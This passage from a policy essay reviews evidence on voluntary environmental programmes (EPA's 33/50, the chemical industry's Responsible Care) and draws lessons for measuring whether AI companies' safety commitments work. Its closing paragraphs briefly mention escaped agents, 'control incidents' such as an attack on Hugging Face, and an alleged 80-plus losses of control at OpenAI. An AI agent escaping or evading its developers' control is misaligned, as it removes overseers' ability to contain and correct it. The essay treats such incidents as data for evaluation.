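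The best evidence for the programme comes from comparing chemicals instead of companies. Before the invitations, releases of the 17 chemicals and of the other chemicals in the inventory were falling at nearly the same rate. From 1990 to 1995, releases of the 15 targeted chemicals not covered by the ban fell by 40%, and those of the non-targeted chemicals by 25%. But the EPA had picked the 17 as priorities, and they may also have attracted more pressure from neighbours, customers and other regulators. 33/50 probably reduced releases at the plants that took part, but by much less than the headline figures.

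Reviews of other voluntary environmental programmes are also lukewarm. A review in Resources (2007), an environmental economics magazine, found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements in several programmes, and concluded that it was hard to recommend them where the aim was a major change in behaviour. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine earlier studies and also found participants' performance disappointing, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Darnall partly blamed weak goals and said specific, challenging ones produce better results. The EPA had a numerical target and a deadline, which most AI commitments lack.

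### Responsible Care

The EPA designed 33/50, but the chemical industry wrote its own programme, Responsible Care. After Bhopal, the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

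Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices without setting targets for results. One code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

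King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. So were larger and better-known firms, which had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation. A company with a poor record had good reason to join because it could learn from cleaner members and use its membership as a defence if something went wrong.

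Members also did not improve faster after joining. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox also found that members improved more slowly than non-members, but this result was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each firm over time. Few firms joined or left in those years, so this test had little power to detect a difference. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

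The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in the same period. A typical member could truthfully have announced a large reduction since joining, but the announcement would not have shown that its competitors were doing better.

King and Lenox considered several innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier. They may also have improved in ways the inventory doesn't capture, such as preparing for emergencies. Responsible Care might also have helped by directing public attention to non-members, a real benefit but an unusual one for an association to offer its members.

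The researchers contrasted the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The institute also had fewer members, and regulation reduced competition between them, so enforcement alone may not explain its success.

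Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002, it had replaced its codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to a defence of the scheme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, called its mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. None of these accounts compares members' emissions before and after certification, so they do not show whether the stricter rules reduced pollution.

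### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

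These two findings conflict less than they appear to. Inspecting every company makes it risky to neglect a promise, whereas a company threatened individually may make a promise just to end the threat. Selection may also contribute, because regulators are more likely to threaten companies that already have problems. Short and Toffel found that plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

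This complicates the theory that a threatened law makes voluntary schemes work. A threat may do more to get companies to sign than to change what they do afterwards. Regular inspection seems more promising for changing their conduct, but neither CAICT nor the OECD inspects the companies that answer its questions.

### What carries over to AI

The same selection problem affects evaluations of AI commitments. Some Seoul signatories already had safety frameworks, much as 33/50's participants were cutting their releases before they joined, so a simple comparison with non-signatories would make earlier work look like an effect of the Seoul commitments. King and Lenox's warning about general codes also applies, because the Chinese promise to maintain a safety team, like the chemical industry's promise to reduce waste, doesn't specify a result.

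These measurements are harder to apply to AI safety. Plants release chemicals every day, and a pound of toluene is the same in Ohio as in Texas. AI safety practice has no agreed unit, and nobody has a table of weights, like the one for arsenic and alcohol, for comparing the harm from a leaked password with the harm from an escaped agent.

Severe harms are also too rare to show whether commitments work. Suppose ten signatories each have a 2% chance of a severe accident every year, and their commitments cut this to 1%. Over five years, the chance that none of them has an accident rises from 36% to 61%. A single accident in that time, or the lack of one, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the commitments worked. King and Lenox had the same difficulty with chemical accidents, which is partly why they studied routine emissions. Their sample also included about 1,500 firms, while no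 more than a few dozen companies have signed any of the main frontier safety commitments.

Control incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, may be AI's closest equivalent to routine emissions. They appear to be frequent enough to count, since California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. But a raw count would make developers look worse for running more agents or monitoring them better, just as careful reporting may have made Responsible Care's members look more polluting. Researchers would need both incident counts and the hours agents had run, including from companies that had made no commitments. They would also lack a baseline, because nobody was collecting these figures from AI developers before their first commitments, whereas the chemical inventory began in 1987, before either programme.
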